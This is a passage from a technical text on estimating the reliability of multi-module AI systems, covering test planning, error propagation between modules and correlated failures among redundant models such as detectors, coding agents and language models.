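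Suppose the shop can afford either 50 more tests of the model or 20 more complete cases. It can use the current posterior to predict how likely each possible result is, and so calculate the average effect of each option before running any tests. The 50 model tests would reduce the standard deviation of R from 0.0279 to about 0.0262, and the 20 complete cases would reduce it to about 0.0259. Matching the 20 complete cases would take about 62 model tests, so the shop should test the model if a complete case costs more than about three times as much as a model test. But even if the shop knew the model's reliability perfectly, uncertainty about the other two modules would keep the standard deviation at about 0.022.

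Wilson and colleagues automate the comparison. For a proposed plan, such as 10 system tests and 40 tests of one component, they draw reliabilities from the current posterior, simulate the planned tests, update the posterior with the results, and record the width of the new 90% interval for the system's reliability. They repeat this many times and score the plan by the 90th percentile of the widths. A genetic algorithm, which creates new plans from the best earlier ones, searches for the lowest-scoring plan that fits the budget.

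For a series system of two components that follows its structure exactly, they recommend spending the whole budget on component tests if a system test costs at least as much as one test of each component, and on system tests if all tests cost the same. Between these cases the best plan is a mixture, but they had not worked out what that mixture should be. Warr, Ritchie and Hamada (2024), in *Augmenting system tests with component tests for reliability assurance*, apply the same idea to assurance tests, which decide whether a system meets a required standard. Earlier methods used component data only to form the prior before such a test, whereas theirs can include component and subsystem tests in the assurance test itself.

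All of these rules favour module tests because the model has ruled out failures that arise only when the modules are joined. Wilson and colleagues relax this assumption with what they call a bias term, β, a form of interaction factor. For two components with reliabilities r₁ and r₂, they set

R/(1 − R) = eᵝ × r₁r₂/(1 − r₁r₂).

The series formula holds if β is zero, and the assembled system is worse than its parts suggest if β is negative. Module tests can't measure β, so the uncertainty it adds to R remains however many of them are run. In the refund agent, a standard deviation of 0.5 for β would mean that assembly might typically change the odds of success by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. That alone would add a standard deviation of about 0.05 to R, more than the uncertainty from all three modules together.

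With β in the model, the best test plan can change completely. Wilson and colleagues began with two successful system tests, five successes in five tests of one component, and nine in ten of the other. With vague priors, these results gave a 90% interval for system reliability of 0.58 to 0.99. They had a budget of 2,500 units for new tests, and each system test cost 30 units and each component test 1. The best plan they found was to run 83 system tests, the most the budget allowed, and spend the remaining 10 units on the first component. Under the series formula, they would have spent the whole budget on component tests. In 90% of the simulated repetitions, the chosen plan reduced the interval's width from 0.41 to about 0.16 or less. Wilson and colleagues expect that, with less initial uncertainty about β, the best plan would split the budget between system and component tests.

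## What changes when one module's errors reach the next?

A module that receives wrong input from another module can fail more often in the assembled system than in its own test. But some errors that look serious in a component test do no harm because a later module corrects them.

### Two modules in a chain

Suppose module A passes its output to module B, and B produces the final result. Then

P(success) = P(A right) · P(B right | A right) + P(A wrong) · P(B recovers | A wrong),

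where the vertical bar means "given that". B recovers if its output is correct although A's was wrong, for example when a tracker fills in a pedestrian whom the detector missed in one image. Say the detector is right on 97% of demands, the tracker is right on 95% of demands when its input is right, and it recovers from 40% of the detector's errors. This gives

0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.9215 + 0.012 = 0.9335,

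or about 0.934. The tracker's output is wrong on 6.65% of demands, compared with 5% in a test on clean inputs, so it fails about a third more often in the system. The series formula gives 0.9215, because it counts every detector error as a system failure.

Testing A alone on demands from the operational profile measures P(A right). Testing B alone on correct inputs measures P(B right | A right) only if those inputs resemble A's correct outputs. For example, a hand-drawn box around a pedestrian fits closely, but a detector's box can be slightly off and still count as correct. If the tracker succeeds on only 90% of such boxes, the system's success rate falls to 88.5%.

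Neither component test measures the recovery rate. Without that rate, engineers know only that the system succeeds on somewhere between 92.15% and 95.15% of demands. This uncertainty matters more when the claimed reliability is higher. Suppose A errs on one demand in 1,000, and B, when its input is right, errs on one in 100,000. If B recovers from 99% of A's errors, the system fails about twice in 100,000 demands. If B recovers from 90% of them, it fails about 11 times.

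To estimate the recovery rate, engineers need a joint test that records both A's output and the final result of each run. In 1,000 such runs, the 97% detector would err about 30 times, enough to estimate the recovery rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If a detector errs only once in 1,000 runs, collecting 100 errors would take about 100,000 runs.

### Causing errors on purpose

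With error injection, engineers don't have to wait for a module to make an error. They deliberately corrupt its output, run the rest of the system on it and record the result. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for a self-driving racing car that can delay sensor data or change the output of any module, and runs up to three times faster than real time.

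A larger experiment tested how a car's control software responds to perception errors. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) simulated cars driving through cross traffic at an intersection without traffic lights. It compared 8,695 normal simulations with 9,661 in which one of six types of error was added to the information passing from perception to control. Missed objects, phantom objects, blind regions, delays and angular drift all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly raise those odds in this scenario.

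The recovery rate is therefore an average over errors with very different consequences:

P(B recovers | A wrong) = Σ P(error type e | A wrong) · P(B recovers | e).

Suppose two thirds of the detector's errors are small position errors and one third are complete misses. The tracker recovers from 60% of the position errors and none of the misses, so it recovers from 40% of errors overall, the figure used above. Engineers then install a detector that is right on 98% of demands, but whose remaining errors are all complete misses. The system succeeds on 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of demands, slightly less than before, although the new detector makes a third fewer errors.

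Injection measures how often B recovers from each type of error. To find how often each type occurs, engineers have to sort the errors from A's component test by type. Nascimento and colleagues wanted their method to suit any perception module, so they designed it to work without a calibrated error distribution, and its users have to supply the frequencies themselves.

The measured recovery rate also depends on which demands engineers inject errors into. Suppose 20% of demands occur in fog. The detector errs on 11% of foggy demands and 1% of clear ones, or 3% overall, and the tracker recovers from 29% of errors in fog and 70% in clear weather. Most real errors happen in fog, so the true recovery rate is about 40%. If engineers inject errors into randomly chosen demands, most of the injected errors will be in clear weather, and the tracker will recover from 62% of them. Engineers can correct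 this by injecting errors where the detector tends to make them, or by reweighting the results to match where real errors occur.

### A model of errors over time

The two-module formula treats demands separately, but a car processes a continuous stream of images, and one bad image can cause errors for some time afterwards. Pan and colleagues model this with an error rate that changes from moment to moment. Each module has a constant rate λ⁰ of primary errors, which come from its own limitations. Each error in the stage before it temporarily raises its rate. For one upstream module with errors at times tⱼ, the total rate at time t is

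λ(t) = λ⁰ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the upstream errors before t. The rate jumps by α immediately after an upstream error, and the extra risk then decays exponentially at speed β, because newer sensor data gradually replace the faulty input. Over time, each upstream error causes α/β further errors on average. If there are several upstream modules, each has its own α and β, and their contributions add up.

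The log does not show which downstream errors are primary and which are propagated, so the model treats the origin of each error as a hidden label. Given values for the parameters, the probability that an error at time t is primary is λ⁰/λ(t), and the probability that upstream error j caused it is j's share of λ(t). The expectation-maximisation algorithm uses these probabilities to estimate the parameters:

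1. Start with a guess for λ⁰, α and β.
2. For every downstream error, calculate the probability that it is primary and the probability that each earlier upstream error caused it.
3. Re-estimate λ⁰ as the expected number of primary errors divided by the observation time. Re-estimate α from the expected number of propagated errors per upstream error, and β from their average delay.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

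With N errors, the second step takes on the order of N² calculations, which becomes slow for long recordings. Pan and colleagues therefore divide the recording into K windows and ignore propagation between them. This is faster, but if the windows are too short, the algorithm misses some real causes and counts propagated errors as primary.

The first trial of the method used artificial data with known parameters. Two upstream modules each made 0.2 errors per unit of time, and one downstream module made 0.5 primary errors. The formula for this trial multiplied α by β, so that α is the average number of downstream errors that each upstream error causes. With α set to 0.3 for each upstream module, the total downstream rate is 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, of which about a fifth is propagated. A test of the downstream module on clean inputs would measure only the primary error rate of 0.5.

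The table gives average estimates from 100 artificial recordings, each 5,000 units long. The last two columns concern the first upstream module.

| | Primary rate λ⁰ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| One window (standard algorithm) | 0.481 | 0.295 | 0.287 |
| 100 windows | 0.494 | 0.281 | 0.290 |
| 500 windows | 0.533 | 0.251 | 0.261 |

The estimates stayed close to the true values with up to 100 windows, but with 500 the algorithm underestimated propagation by about a sixth. A statistical test used to choose K consistently selected windows 50 units long, regardless of the recording's length.

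The estimates also show that the method needs a lot of data. With one window, the estimate of α had a standard deviation of 0.047 between recordings, about a sixth of α's true value, even though each recording contains about 5,000 errors at these error rates. A system reliable enough to put on the road would take far longer to produce that many errors, which is one reason to inject them.

### The driving simulation

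For a more realistic trial, Pan and colleagues used a physics-based driving simulator whose modules communicate through the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for robot software. Their error injector intercepts messages between modules, adds noise to camera images or deletes some lidar points, and passes the damaged data on. They injected errors into a camera detector and a lidar detector and recorded errors in the localisation module that combined the detectors' results.

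They took the injection probabilities from published measurements of detectors in bad weather:

| | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | 0% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Lidar detector | 0% | 25% | 50% | 60% |

In four scenarios, the weather lasted for the whole 200-second drive. In three more, the snow, rain or fog was intermittent, and the team injected errors only from 50 to 100 seconds and from 150 to 200 seconds. The team simulated each scenario 30 times, fitted the model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20.

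The propagation model had a lower average prediction error than three standard models of software failures in all seven scenarios. One of the standard models has a constant error rate, and the other two, the Musa–Okumoto and Gompertz models, let the rate change smoothly over time. The propagation model's advantage was small in constant weather and large in intermittent weather.

None of the three competitors uses information about upstream errors, so they were unlikely to track the effects of weather that switched on and off. The result shows that this information helps to predict downstream errors. It is weaker evidence for the exponential decay, because a cruder model that also used upstream errors might have done as well. The trial also counted localisation errors rather than collisions, and predicting collisions would require extending the model through planning and control. Pan and colleagues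 say the next step is to apply the model to operational data from real vehicles.

### What the model leaves out

The propagation model makes two assumptions about dependence between modules. The first is that an error can reach a module only through the stage immediately before it. This fails when a later module also reads earlier data. In the refund agent, both the language model and the checker read the document that retrieval found, so if retrieval returns last year's policy, it misleads the checker even if the language model ignores it. The assumption also fails when there is feedback, as when a planning error moves the car and so changes what its cameras record next.

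The other assumption is that modules in the same stage err independently, given external conditions such as the weather. Camera and lidar detectors trained on the same recordings might both miss pedestrians pushing bicycles, for example, and weather data would not reveal this. Such correlated failures matter most in redundant systems.

The constant primary rate is another simplification, which Pan and colleagues justify by the strict safety standards that cars must meet. But heavy rain could directly cause errors in both detection and localisation. In a model that omits rain, localisation errors that occur shortly after detection errors could be counted as propagated. Engineers who then improved the detector would find that many of the localisation errors remained. Injecting faults in dry simulated weather can separate the two explanations, because only the injected fault changes.

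### Data that stop at one level

Fitting such a model requires a record of errors in several modules during the same run. Neither recordings for testing perception modules nor California's takeover reports provide this. The other public datasets that Pan and colleagues list also cover only one level. Collections of image classifiers' mistakes cover single modules, and the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems, covers whole systems.

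*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) introduces DR-AIR, a public repository of AI reliability data with separate categories for algorithms, modules and whole systems. One algorithm dataset has 252 results from experiments on two classifiers with unbalanced training data. Another records how often an image classifier fails when someone deliberately alters the images to mislead it.

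The AI Incident Database listed 878 incidents when Zheng and colleagues described it. They warn that nobody can calculate a failure probability from it, because the number of systems in use is unknown and many incidents go unreported. They attribute the general shortage of data partly to companies keeping reliability records private and partly to universities lacking comparable test facilities. A repository makes existing data easier to find, but researchers would need developers to release logs that follow the same demands through the whole system to measure recovery rates.

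### When a better module makes the system worse

So far we have assumed that B's success rate on correct inputs stays the same when A changes. In systems built from machine-learning models it may not, because B can come to depend on the particular way A presents its results, which is called entanglement. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can worsen a later one, even after engineers retrain the later one on the new outputs. They call this a self-defeating improvement.

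To explain it, they compare the trained downstream model w with the best possible model w*, which is not restricted to the upstream model's output. Let v be the upstream model, w† the best possible downstream model that uses v's output, and w†ₕ the best one of the type the engineers chose, such as a linear classifier. If L is the expected loss, meaning the average penalty for errors, then

L(w with v) − L(w*) = [L(w† with v) − L(w*)] + [L(w†ₕ with v) − L(w† with v)] + [L(w with v) − L(w†ₕ with v)].

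The first bracket is the upstream error, the loss due to shortcomings in v's output. It can grow even when v improves on its own test, if that test rewards the wrong things. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may do so by representing all dogs alike, which makes its output useless for telling breeds apart. The second is the approximation error, which grows if v's better output has a pattern too complex for the chosen type of downstream model. The third is the estimation error, which grows if the new pattern is learnable but requires more training examples than the engineers have.

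When a downstream model uses two upstream models, its performance also depends on how compatible they are. If their errors cancel out, correcting one model leaves the other's errors uncancelled. If an improved model starts to make the same predictions as the other, the downstream model loses the extra information it got from having both.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a system that detects cars and pedestrians from a pair of cameras. The upstream model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Nearby points shift more, so the system can calculate depth from disparity and build a three-dimensional picture for its detectors. The team trained one upstream model to minimise depth error and another to minimise disparity error, then retrained the detectors on each model's output. The second model did better on the chosen component test, with an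 average disparity error of 1.21 compared with 1.28 for the first.

The table shows the detectors' average precision in three dimensions, a score out of 100. Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet are two detector designs.

| | Older disparity model | Improved disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
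| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Perfect disparities would have greatly improved every detector, but this partial improvement made three of the four scores worse. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars were far away. The model was arguably better only by a measure that did not suit the task. This can easily happen in practice because developers often have to choose a module's test without knowing all the systems that will use it.

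The pedestrian result is harder to dismiss, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was more accurate. The detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were noisier with the new model, and Wu and colleagues suspected that this made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new model scored higher than the older one with both detectors. With Point-RCNN, however, its score rose only to 34.20, about the same as the older model's score before the training data changed.

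### Correcting modules by hand

An earlier study, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017), measured how correcting one module's output affects a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns them into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker picks the one that fits the picture best. Paid online workers corrected each module's output for 1,000 photographs. The researchers then ran the later modules on the corrected output and had workers judge the captions.

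| Correction | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Visual detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Visual detector, all | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three modules | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected that improving the detector would help most, but correcting the reranker helped more. Correcting the activity words left the captions slightly worse, though a difference of seven photographs in 1,000 could be chance. Nushi and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the language model, which sometimes could not form a sensible sentence even from the right words.

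One photograph shows the problem more clearly. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system described a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer. After workers corrected the list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, but there was no such person in the photograph. The language model had assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses, so it added a person wearing them.

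Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, trace such results to the lack of specifications for learned models. They compare the captioning system with tax software, in which each calculation is either right or wrong for its input. Correcting one calculation can expose an existing bug in a later one. A caption model has no such definition of a correct output, and it may have learned to compensate for the previous module's usual mistakes. They add that ordinary software has similar problems when its parts interact in unforeseen ways, as when call forwarding and call waiting compete for the same phone call.

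### Evidence from newer systems

Like the older captioning program and stereo detector, systems built from recent language models suffer from entanglement. Developers often replace a language model with its newer version and leave everything else unchanged. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the effect on programs that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. After an upgrade from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0, 22.6% of previously correct judgements became wrong. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the share was 4.8% with one judging method and 11.5% with another, so the damage depended on the rest of the program.

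These figures count only losses, and an upgrade can gain more than it loses. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older version's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer version's, so the upgrade was an improvement overall.

*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) provides clearer evidence that helping one module can harm the whole. It studied language models that solve mathematics problems in stages, where each stage sees only what the previous one wrote. Some pipelines lost up to 40.5 percentage points of accuracy at the interfaces between stages, mainly because later stages no longer had the original problem. Showing the problem to the stage after a lossy interface helped. Showing it to the stage before the interface instead made the results worse than doing nothing for all seven models compared on one of the two problem sets. Changing the instruction for a single stage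 raised one model's accuracy loss from 4.5 points to 36.5.

Dividing A's outputs into right and wrong may be too coarse. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) examined agents that work over several sessions, with one language model taking over from another partway through. The new model's performance shifted towards its predecessor's, and models generally did better after taking over from a stronger one. Across pairs of models and tasks, the size of the shift correlated at 0.93 with the difference in ability between the two models. The correlation was still 0.91 when the researchers compared only runs with identical successes and failures in the earlier sessions. A later module's success can therefore depend on features of the earlier work that a pass/fail score does not record. The paper cautions, however, that the correlation doesn't prove that copied behaviour caused the shift.

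*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) describes a way to study such dependence directly. It divides a customer-service agent into four language-model modules and replaces the output of those before the module under study with output from a stronger model. It then compares the agent's final performance when the module under study responds to the better input with its performance when that module's output is held at what it was before. The difference is the part of the effect that passes through that module, and it can be negative. The method resembles error injection, except that it improves a module's input instead of corrupting it. Developers can use it to find out whether a repair would lower the agent's performance before they build it.

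### Structure functions when better parts can do harm

The series and redundant structure functions are monotone, so changing a module from failed to working never makes the system fail. If module failures are also independent, making a module more reliable never makes the system less reliable. Developers rely on this when they choose what to improve. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), which proposes a way to pick a language model for each module, explicitly assumes that the system's performance rises with that of every module. Without an assumption like this, developers would have to try every combination of models, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules.

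The teddy bear example violates monotonicity on a single demand, because a correct word list led to a worse caption than an incorrect one. The forecast for the stereo system would be wrong even with a monotone structure function, because changing the upstream model also changed how well the detectors worked.

In the two-module example, suppose an upgrade raises A's reliability from 97% to 99%. If B behaves as before, the system's reliability rises from 93.35% to 94.45%. But if B's success rate on correct inputs drops from 95% to below about 93.9%, the system becomes less reliable than it was before the upgrade. A joint Bayesian analysis with a fixed structure function would miss this decline. Good test results for A would raise the estimate of the system's reliability, and further tests of A would narrow the uncertainty around that estimate.

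An analyst can account for the change by treating B's two conditional success rates as uncertain again after every upgrade of A. The analyst can centre the priors for these rates on results from the old version, but should make them wide enough to allow for a drop, then update them with runs of the new version. An interaction factor would account for the same uncertainty but would not show its source.

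Running both versions on the same recorded cases makes a change in failures easier to detect. Suppose the old version fails on 67 of 1,000 cases, and the new one corrects 10 of those failures but adds 30 others. The net increase of 20 failures has a standard error of about 6. If each version ran on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the standard error would be about 12, and the same increase could easily be due to chance.

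A Bayesian network with a separate success probability for every combination of right and wrong modules does not require monotonicity, but each added module doubles the number of combinations, so the network soon needs too much data. Kästner and colleagues mention a version of Baidu's Apollo driving software that used 18 learned models, which have 262,144 combinations. Most of these would never occur in any practical number of test drives. Analysts therefore have to assume that most modules do not affect one another directly, and use injection and joint tests to check the connections where an error would do the most damage.

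## Can redundant modules be tested separately and their failure rates multiplied?

Showing that a system is very reliable takes an enormous number of tests, and redundancy seems to reduce that number. Suppose a car has two channels for detecting pedestrians, one using cameras and one using lidar, and either can trigger the brakes. If each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the two fail independently, both miss one pedestrian in 1,000,000.

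By the zero-failure formula, testing the pair as a whole to that level takes about 3 million demands. Testing each channel alone takes about 3,700, even though each must be tested to 97.5% confidence to support a combined claim at 95%. The supplier Mobileye has publicly made a similar argument for cars in which one subsystem uses only cameras and another uses only radar and lidar.

However, a very small departure from independence is enough to spoil the multiplication.

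### The effect of a small correlation

Let X₁ be 1 if the first channel fails on a demand and 0 if it works, and define X₂ in the same way for the second channel. If their failure probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the definition of covariance gives

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(X₁, X₂).

The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of X₁ and X₂, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). If both channels have the same failure probability p, then

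P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²,

where the approximation holds for small p. The table gives the result for two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands.

| Correlation ρ | Failures of the pair per million demands | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 2 | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 600 | 1.7 times |

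With ρ = 0.01, the pair fails on about 1.1 demands in 100,000, which is eleven times as often as the multiplication predicts. Dividing the formula by p gives the probability that the second channel fails when the first does, which is about ρ + p. The lidar would therefore miss 1.1% of the pedestrians that the camera missed, instead of 0.1%. An engineer who examined 100 camera failures would probably find that the lidar had detected all of the missed pedestrians, or all but one.

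Improving the channels helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If each channel becomes ten times more reliable and ρ stays at 0.01, the pair becomes about 11 times more reliable, not 100 times.

### If nobody knows the dependence

The modules' separate failure rates still limit the system's failure rate, even if we don't know how often the modules fail together. Two redundant modules cannot both fail more often than the more reliable one does. A series system cannot fail less often than its worst module, or more often than the sum of the modules' failure rates. For two modules that each fail on 0.1% of demands, the limits on the system's failure rate are as follows.

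| Arrangement | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 0.1% | 0.1999% | 0.2% |
| Redundant | 0% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

In a series system, assuming independence gives almost the most pessimistic estimate, because correlated failures occur on the same demands, leaving more demands free of failure. The refund agent's three modules have estimated failure rates of 2.9%, 4.9% and 3.9%. If they keep these rates when joined, the agent handles between 88.2% and 95.1% of cases correctly, however their failures are correlated. The independence estimate of 88.7% is near the bottom of that range. In a redundant system, however, assuming independence can understate the failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

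Voting can make a system less reliable than a single module. Consider a system that has three modules, each failing on 1% of demands, and needs at least two of them to work. If the modules fail independently, the system fails on 0.03% of demands. But if exactly two modules fail together every time there is a failure, the system fails on 1.5% of demands.

### Demands that are hard for every version

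In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee explained why separately developed programs should fail together even if their developers never communicate. Some demands are hard for everyone. Let p₁(d) and p₂(d) be the probabilities that the two channels fail on a demand of type d, and suppose that they fail independently once the type of demand is fixed. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the result as a product plus a covariance:

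P(both fail) = Σ π(d) p₁(d) p₂(d) = p₁p₂ + Cov(p₁(D), p₂(D)),

where D is a demand drawn from the operational profile. If the same demands are hard for both channels, the covariance is positive.

The detector from the previous section errs on 11% of demands in fog and 1% in clear weather. With fog on 20% of demands, it errs on 3% overall. If a second detector has the same error rates, multiplying their overall rates gives a 0.09% chance that both err on a demand. The true figure is 0.2 × 0.11² + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.25%, almost three times as high, even though neither detector affects the other and they err independently within each kind of weather.

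Littlewood and Miller replied in 1989 that developers can make the covariance negative by choosing methods that tend to fail on different demands. Suppose the second detector uses radar. It errs on 1% of demands in fog but on 3.5% in clear weather, when the streets are busier, so it also errs on 3% overall. Both detectors now err together on 0.2 × 0.11 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.035 = 0.05% of demands, compared with 0.09% if their errors were independent. Developers still have to find out whether a particular pair of channels has this advantage.

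### Programs written separately

Software engineers had already tried to use redundancy in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities work from the same specification, without contact with one another, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, they ran the versions on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

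Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidates, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 versions never failed. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

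Many of the faulty versions contained the same mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain the points. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

Voting still helped. Over all 17,296 possible groups of three, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131. The worst group failed 419 times, and the worst single version 10,469 times. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the technique is useful. But their figures imply that, under independence, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times per million, since the 115 expected coincidences are spread over 1,128 pairs of versions and each group contains three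 pairs. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of three, rather than the factor of more than 1,000 that multiplying failure rates would predict, because two versions with the same mistake outvote the third.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study covering more kinds of task, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, then discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Among the remaining programs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than independence would predict on ordinary test inputs, and 72% did on extreme inputs.

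They then measured how much majority voting improved reliability. The average reliability of a single program was 0.88. Voting raised it to 0.90 with three versions, which was 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and to 0.91 with five, which was 44%.

| Versions that vote | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 27% of the possible gain | 44% |
| Five | 24% | 44% |

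Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the model's instructions barely helped. The least correlated pair of models obtained 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five. But even the most reliable pair reached a reliability of only 0.97, while the best single model reached 0.98. A developer who already has a much better model can lose reliability by adding votes from weaker ones.

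Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same fault. A test with few inputs could easily make such programs look diverse.

### Image classifiers trained separately

Engineers might hope to make perception channels independent by training them on different data. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested this in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* They trained pairs of small neural networks on two public image collections, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The networks in a pair could differ in their training images, their designs and how their starting values were set. They trained each arrangement ten times.

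Giving the networks different designs and starting values barely changed the correlation between their errors. Training them on different images lowered it, but the networks also became less accurate. The last two columns of the table below follow from the correlation formula and the average accuracies.

| Pair of networks | Correlation | Average accuracy | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
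|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, all the same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters, all different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs, all the same | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% | 8% |
| Photographs, all different | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% | 11% |

The less correlated pairs were therefore no better at avoiding simultaneous errors, and on photographs they were worse. Choosing a design only for its low correlation would not have reduced these errors.

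Eckhardt and Lee's account suggests also checking whether the errors become independent once the images are sorted by difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues divided the images into eight equal groups according to how uncertain the networks were. When the networks were trained on separate images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.23 to 0.28 in the most uncertain group, which was still too high for independence. It was close to 1 in the most confident groups, so when both networks were confident and one made an error, the other nearly always did too. Mislabelled images could produce this pattern, because every good network's correct answer would be counted as an error.

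The team also added a training penalty that discouraged two networks from making the same mistake. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. An extreme penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

Different views of the same object worked better. The researchers rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits and gave each of five networks a flat image from a different angle. The average correlation between networks was only about 0.24. Single networks were right on 70% to 82% of digits, and adding up the five networks' probabilities gave 89%. At least one of the five was right on 97%, but a rule that needs only one correct network is of little use for naming a digit, since nobody knows which one is right. For detecting pedestrians,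 a similar rule means braking whenever any channel reports one, which includes braking for every channel's false alarms.

These were small networks and simple tasks by present standards, so the exact correlations are a poor guide to those in a modern car. The experiments still show that training networks on separate data is weak evidence that they fail independently.

### Language models that share wrong answers

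The refund agent's language model and checker are redundant against improper payments, and a cautious shop might buy them from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this is likely to make by comparing 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042.

The measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the smaller set of models, the average was 60%, while random guessing among the wrong options would have given 33%. In the larger set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

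Unlike ρ, this measure covers only questions that both models got wrong and ignores how often that happened, so it can rise while simultaneous failures become rarer. That may be why Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less correlated, whereas Kim and colleagues found that stronger models' wrong answers were more alike. For a vote or a checker that compares answers, agreement on a wrong answer is the dangerous case, because nothing alerts the system to the error.

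Shared errors can also distort the tests of individual components. Developers often use one language model to grade another, and a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how far adding more models can help. In their theory, each model has a hidden score on each question, made up of a part that all models share and a part of its own. The model errs if its score falls below a threshold. If the hidden scores have correlation r and every model errs with probability ε, the error rate of the best possible combination of infinitely many models is

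Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√r),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the share of questions on which the shared part is bad enough that a typical model is more likely wrong than right. For ε = 20% and r = 0.55, the limit is about 13%. With independent errors it would be zero.

The value of 0.55 is the average estimated correlation between hidden scores for twelve models on 8,366 yes/no medical questions. The correlation between the errors themselves is lower. The models included GPT-4.1 and an early GPT-5, so they are no longer the strongest available. Hidden-score correlations were 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families.

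Turkmen and colleagues then chose models by how much information each added to those already selected. Five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On general-knowledge questions, six models chosen this way had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9%. Choosing for diversity lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point in both cases.

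### Proving that the correlation is low

Measured correlations of 0.2 to 0.7 are far too high to justify multiplying failure rates, but a manufacturer might claim that its own channels are less correlated. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data would be needed to support such a claim.

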